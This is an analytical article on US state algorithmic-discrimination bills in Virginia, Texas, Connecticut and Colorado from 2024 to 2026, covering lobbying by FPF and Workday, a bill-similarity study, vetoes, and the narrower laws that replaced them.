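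FPF's denial about Europe is harder to reconcile with its earlier writing. In her op-ed, Rice praised Connecticut's bill for drawing on "lessons from the European Union AI Act", and FPF, in its post on the Senate vote, described the bill as comparable in scale to that act. A bill can draw lessons from a law without importing it, and Rice also credited American guidance and corporate practice. Still, FPF treated the European connection as a strength in 2024 but was distancing itself from that connection two weeks after Vance criticized European regulation in Paris.

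### Cruz's letter

Cruz, a Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky on April 7. His letter, Senate Commerce Committee (2025), is the best evidence of the website edits. In February 2024, FPF had announced grants "to Advance White House Executive Order of Artificial Intelligence". It later changed the headline so that the grants were for "Privacy Enhancing Technologies & AI", and removed references to equity. Cruz cited an archived copy of the original. Polonetsky's February statement had not mentioned the change. FPF evidently wanted to play down its connection to Biden's policies once Trump had ordered agencies to end "equity-related" grants, but the edits are little evidence of who wrote the state bills.

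Cruz argued that members of the steering committee had introduced bills to address FPF's priorities, such as disparate impact. As evidence, he cited comments that Rice had filed with Connecticut's legislature on February 28, 2024. But Maroney's bill had appeared three weeks earlier, and think tanks routinely file comments on bills, as Thierer did in Virginia and Connecticut. In a footnote, Cruz also said FPF had assisted with "state AI laws" in Virginia, Texas and Colorado. He did not say how FPF had assisted, and only Colorado's bill had become law.

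In the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Cruz called FPF "a key player" in creating the Texas bill and accused it of using federal grants to advocate for state AI laws. In his letter, he had only wondered how far the grants influenced FPF's work in the states.

Cruz gave FPF until April 21 to list the employees who had worked with the group, the meetings it had taken part in and the webpages it had changed since the November election. He also asked for its communications about those meetings. These records could have settled much of the dispute, but FPF does not appear to have published a reply.

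By then the working group had stopped meeting. In September 2025, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy started a State AI Policy Forum for legislators and their staff. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) described invitation-only sessions under the Chatham House Rule, with a steering committee of legislators to guide the choice of topics. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* called the forum a chance for a fresh start. Its format is much like the old group's, but Princeton did not present it as a successor and said it would focus on knowledge "rather than outcomes".

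### Workday's model bill

Some of the text may have come from a company instead. In 2024, The Record obtained a confidential model bill belonging to Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff. The Record found close matches to central parts of the model in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model. Clyde Shavers, a Washington legislator, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies on his bill. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, so sponsors there may have copied from other states.

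Critics worried most about a clause that limited the rules to tools designed or marketed to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. They said that without independent audits, it would be hard to disprove an employer's claim to be exempt. Workday replied that the law should distinguish such tools from those that inform a person who remains in control and accountable. Workday had a direct interest, since a job applicant was suing it over alleged discrimination by its hiring software. The company said the suit had no merit.

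A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the working group on March 1, 2024. All six bills had appeared by February 15, so the matches cannot have come from that meeting. Maroney, at least, had received the text directly from Workday.

Workday also lost the argument over its most controversial clause in Connecticut, where the Senate passed a version in April with the broader "substantial factor" standard. Virginia's later "principal basis" test was closer to what Workday wanted, but that does not show Workday wrote it.

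Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, tested Workday's influence on a larger scale. Their study, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, covered 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers split each bill into sentences and compared those of at least ten words with the sentences of three model bills. They scored each pair by how much text they would have to insert or delete to turn one sentence into the other, so a sentence with a few altered words still counted as a match. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 percent or more.

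Nine bills passed that test for Workday's model: three from 2023, five from 2024 and one from early 2025. The results largely confirmed The Record's findings and added an Oklahoma bill, but Connecticut's SB 2 fell below the threshold.

The two findings on Connecticut can both be right. The threshold measures how much text a bill shares with a model, so a copied clause that decides whether a law covers an employer counts as only one sentence. The researchers also used only the latest version of each bill, while The Record examined Maroney's bill before the Senate passed its revised version. And they cut bills longer than 5,000 words down to the passages around their search terms, which could have removed some matches.

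One of the ACLU's lawyers had criticized Workday's model in The Record's article, so the ACLU was not neutral. The Connecticut result is more credible because it did not help the ACLU's case. Twelve bills closely matched a model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil rights group, more than matched Workday's, and four closely matched ALEC's. No bill from Colorado, Connecticut or Virginia closely matched any of the three models, so Workday's probably supplied little of the final text in those states.

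Pham and colleagues did not test Thierer's claim, however, because they did not use the working group's framework as one of their models. Someone with a copy of the framework could compare it with the 2025 bills in the same way. The strongest evidence for his claim would be shared passages that are not in Colorado's law or Connecticut's earlier bill, since sponsors could not have taken those from either text.

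## What happened to the bills, and why?

None of the four states now has a law that makes companies take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and write impact assessments. Governor Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill, and Capriglione replaced his Texas bill. Connecticut dropped those duties before it passed a law in 2026, and Colorado repealed its 2024 act before it took effect. Business groups and the Trump administration pushed for this result. But the Democratic governors of Connecticut and Colorado had objected to the bills in May 2024, before Trump returned to office.

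### Virginia

The Virginia Senate passed HB 2094 by 21 votes to 19 on February 19, 2025. *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* (Andrews, 2025) reported a four-vote margin in the House of Delegates, and Pluribus News reported that the bill passed along party lines. Governor Youngkin, a Republican, could have sent it back with amendments, but he vetoed it on March 24. An override required two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 votes in the Senate, six more than the bill had received there.

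In *Governor's Veto* (2025), Virginia Governor Youngkin argued that existing laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy, data use and libel. He thought the bill's "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry and would burden small firms without legal departments the most. He also expected it to reduce jobs and investment in the state. He cited his Executive Order 30 of 2024 as proof that he supported responsible AI, but he described its safeguards as applying to the executive branch, so they would not help someone rejected by a private employer's software.

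Thierer and his colleague Robert Melvin had made the points about existing law and small firms in their February 20 letter for the R Street Institute, but so had other opponents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had told Youngkin on February 19 that lawmakers should rely on existing laws first, and that HB 2094, unlike Virginia's privacy law, gave small businesses no explicit relief. ALEC Action (2025), an advocacy group affiliated with ALEC, also recommended relying on existing law in a February 28 letter.

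Youngkin's statement left out the arguments more particular to Thierer, those about Europe, speculative harms and the working group. Youngkin did write that the bill risked "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off", which is close to Vice President Vance's warning, quoted in the R Street letter, that regulation could kill an industry "just as it's taking off". He or his staff could have taken the phrase from the letter or from Vance's widely reported speech, or thought of it themselves.

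Technology companies lobbied against the bill over its cost. A writer from the Chamber of Progress put the cost of compliance at $290 million in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), published five days before the veto. R Street's much lower figure for the same estimate was probably an error, since the $290 million figure came from the coalition itself.

Some consumer advocates were also glad to see the bill fail. EPIC welcomed the veto in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) because the bill had so many exemptions that it would have been "almost meaningless in practice". A policy analyst at Consumer Reports told Pluribus News that many companies could have evaded the bill. EPIC had supported Connecticut's bill a month earlier, so it did not oppose the general design. Maldonado's compromises lost her the support of groups that wanted regulation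 without winning over business groups.

Laura Caroli, writing for CSIS, thought the "true reason" for the veto was the state's "Republican majority" and the Trump administration's opposition to regulation. She was wrong about the majority. Skadden's *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions About the Future* (2025) noted that Democrats controlled the General Assembly, which is how the bill reached Youngkin. Her larger point is more plausible, since the vote was partisan and Youngkin's reasons matched the administration's. But Democratic governors elsewhere had similar worries about cost and startups, so a Democrat in Youngkin's place might also have asked for changes.

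Virginia soon became a partial test of this, because Democrats won full control of the state's government in November 2025. Maldonado, who had promised to try again, explained that month in Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2025) that federal threats to block state AI laws had made legislators rethink their approach. She said she would focus first on disclosure and transparency, and bring back parts of HB 2094 for health care only. She also conceded a practical objection to the earlier proposals, that too few people had the skills to audit AI systems.

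The threats became more concrete in December, when President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026, Virginia legislators put off most of the session's AI bills until 2027. Maldonado told WHRO (2026) that the House was weighing "the potential targeting of Virginia". She had thought her own child safety bill was fairly safe, because the order let states regulate that subject, but then the White House warned Utah about a bill on the same subject. A committee also postponed a bill on chatbots and minors, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026). Youngkin's departure had removed the most likely source of a veto, but by then Virginia's Democrats were worried about the federal government.

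### Texas

Capriglione filed his October 2024 draft as HB 1709, but on March 14, 2025, he replaced it with a new bill, HB 149. Youngkin's veto came ten days later, so it cannot have caused the change. In his March analysis for the R Street Institute, Thierer said the first version had met "widespread opposition".

HB 149 dropped HB 1709's high-risk category and the duties attached to it. As introduced, it dealt mainly with the state government's own use of AI and with systems that discriminated by political viewpoint or incited crime. The law that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Under the law, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent.

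In the earlier example, a hiring tool rejects women at twice the rate of equally qualified men. HB 1709 would have required the employer to assess that risk in advance, but the enacted law does not. The difference in rejection rates would not prove a violation of the enacted law. The women would have to rely on older civil rights law.

This was the most complete change of direction in the four states, but it did not satisfy everyone who had opposed HB 1709. Reason's *Texas Could Blow Its Shot at Leading the AI Revolution*, written after HB 149 passed the Texas House, still objected to the bill's new AI council, its cost of more than $25 million, and its 20 new state employees.

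### Connecticut

Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, stopped Maroney's first bill by threatening to veto it. After the Senate passed it in April 2024, he said he was not convinced that people wanted "50 states each doing their own thing", as Fortune reported. He also worried that startups would go to Georgia or Texas.

Lamont said he would rather see the states act "as a collective". Maroney's working group was trying to do that, although its members were legislators and Lamont had governors in mind. Texas was also a poor example of a state that would leave startups alone, because five months later Capriglione published a draft broader than Connecticut's bill.

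The administration still objected when Maroney tried again in 2025. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) records that the General Law Committee approved the new SB 2 on March 21, over the objections of Daniel O'Keefe, Lamont's commissioner for economic development. O'Keefe called the antidiscrimination rules unnecessary and feared that companies would leave the state rather than comply. He preferred to build on existing law, and suggested a regional approach if Congress did not act. The state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities strongly supported the bill. The Senate later removed the bill's main duties, but the bill still did not become law.

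The third attempt succeeded. Connecticut's House gave final approval to SB 5 on May 1, 2026, according to Dechert's *Bipartisan Support For AI Regulation In Connecticut* (2026). Lamont announced on June 2 that he had signed it. Law firms disagree about the day he signed. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) gives May 27, while Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, give May 29.

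Much of the new law covers chatbots, social media feeds for minors, whistleblowers at AI companies and training for workers rather than algorithmic discrimination. In the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), Lamont said the state could no longer wait for Washington, though he was talking mainly about children and social media. He thanked Maroney, with whom he had failed to agree on a bill in 2024, for working with his office on the text.

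The surviving part of Maroney's original project applies only to employment. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an employer that uses software to score job applicants must send each of them a written notice before it decides, if the score "meaningfully alters the outcome". The notice must state the software's purpose and trade name, the kinds of personal data it uses, where the data came from and how the software will assess the data. The developer must give the employer the information it needs to write the notice. These duties apply to software deployed from October 1, 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce them.

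The employer does not have to assess the software for bias, and Marmor and colleagues pointed out that the law never uses the term "algorithmic discrimination". The employment sections also do not entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation or to human review. The law addresses EPIC's complaint that people do not know when software is used to evaluate them, but an applicant still would not learn how much her score had counted.

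One section does change discrimination law itself. Since October 1, 2026, an employer has not been able to defend itself against a discrimination complaint by saying that it used software. However, the state's human rights commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test without requiring them to. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), the committee's version would have gone further for both employers and individuals, by making testing a defense and by letting people correct data that an employer had obtained from others.

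NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, asked Lamont to veto SB 5. It argued, as Thierer had about the earlier bills, that existing law already covered the harm. It also predicted that employers would give up carefully tested software because they could no longer rely on it as evidence of good faith. The second objection is weak, since the law expressly allows a court to consider the testing.

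### Colorado

Thierer treated Colorado's law as a warning to other states. In his March 2025 analysis for the R Street Institute, he called the law "fundamentally flawed" and wrote that its problems had appeared even before it took effect.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had shared some of this unease when he signed SB 24-205 on May 17, 2024. He said it would "create a complex compliance regime", asked for a federal approach that would override differing state rules, and ordered a task force to review the law. The task force finished in early 2025 without settling the main disputes, and listed issues "with firm disagreement on approach". Thierer blamed groups that wanted stricter rules and that opposed every attempt to soften the law.

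In August 2025 the legislature moved the law's start date from February to June 30, 2026, to give itself more time. The AI company xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24. The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27.

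Four days later, Rodriguez and other Democratic leaders introduced SB 26-189 to replace the law. The bill met little opposition. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it 34 to 1 on May 7, the House passed an amended version 57 to 6 on May 9, and the Senate accepted the changes on May 12. Polis signed it on May 14.

The replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also leaves out the diversity provision that the Justice Department had attacked, as Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reported. It still does more for individuals than Connecticut's law, however:

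| | Connecticut SB 5 (employment sections) | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Employment | Employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services |
| Duty of reasonable care | No | No |
| Impact assessments | No | No |
| Notice that software is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | No | Within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | No | On request |
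| Human review | No | On request |
| Main duties begin | October 2027 | January 2027 |

Colorado's new law may require explanations for rejected applicants in more cases than Virginia's vetoed bill would have, because the legislature's summary of it does not limit explanations to decisions that used outside data.

Some of this history supports Thierer. Rodriguez, who sponsored the original law, told CBS News that it was "pretty aggressive" and that he had been "a little bit ahead" of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Polis had spent two years asking for a revision, and almost every legislator eventually voted for one. Colorado had passed a law before its supporters and critics could agree on how to make it work.

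But we can't tell from Colorado whether such a law drives companies away, because no company ever had to comply with it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* says only that many people in the technology industry feared firms would avoid the state. Federal pressure also makes it harder to tell whether legislators repealed the law because of its merits. The replacement appeared a week after the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit, though the June deadline and Polis's requests gave legislators other reasons to hurry.

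Colorado's legislators also drew a different lesson than Thierer did, keeping some duties that apply before anyone has shown harm, including documentation from developers and notice to consumers. Those duties begin on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says xAI's suit could delay them.

### Other states

Legislators in fifteen more states introduced algorithmic discrimination bills in early 2025, according to MultiState's count in Pluribus News. Not all were copies of the Colorado law, and at least five failed within weeks. New York's bill was still waiting for a vote a year later, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

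| States | Status of the 2025 bills | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, Hawaii, Maryland, New Mexico, Vermont | Dead or apparently dead | March 2025 |
| California, Massachusetts, Nebraska | Pending | March 2025 |
| Arkansas, Illinois, Iowa, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island | Introduced | March 2025 |
| New York | Introduced, not passed | February 2026 |

Thierer saw Youngkin's veto and the Texas rewrite as "a potentially important turning point". Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, disagreed at the time. He blamed the failures on short legislative sessions and budget crises, and told Pluribus News that nobody had expected Texas to pass strong regulation. Thierer's forecast was more accurate about the duty of care and the impact assessments. Colorado, the only state to have enacted them, dropped both. His forecast was less accurate about regulation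 in general, because Connecticut and Colorado later passed disclosure rules with bipartisan support.
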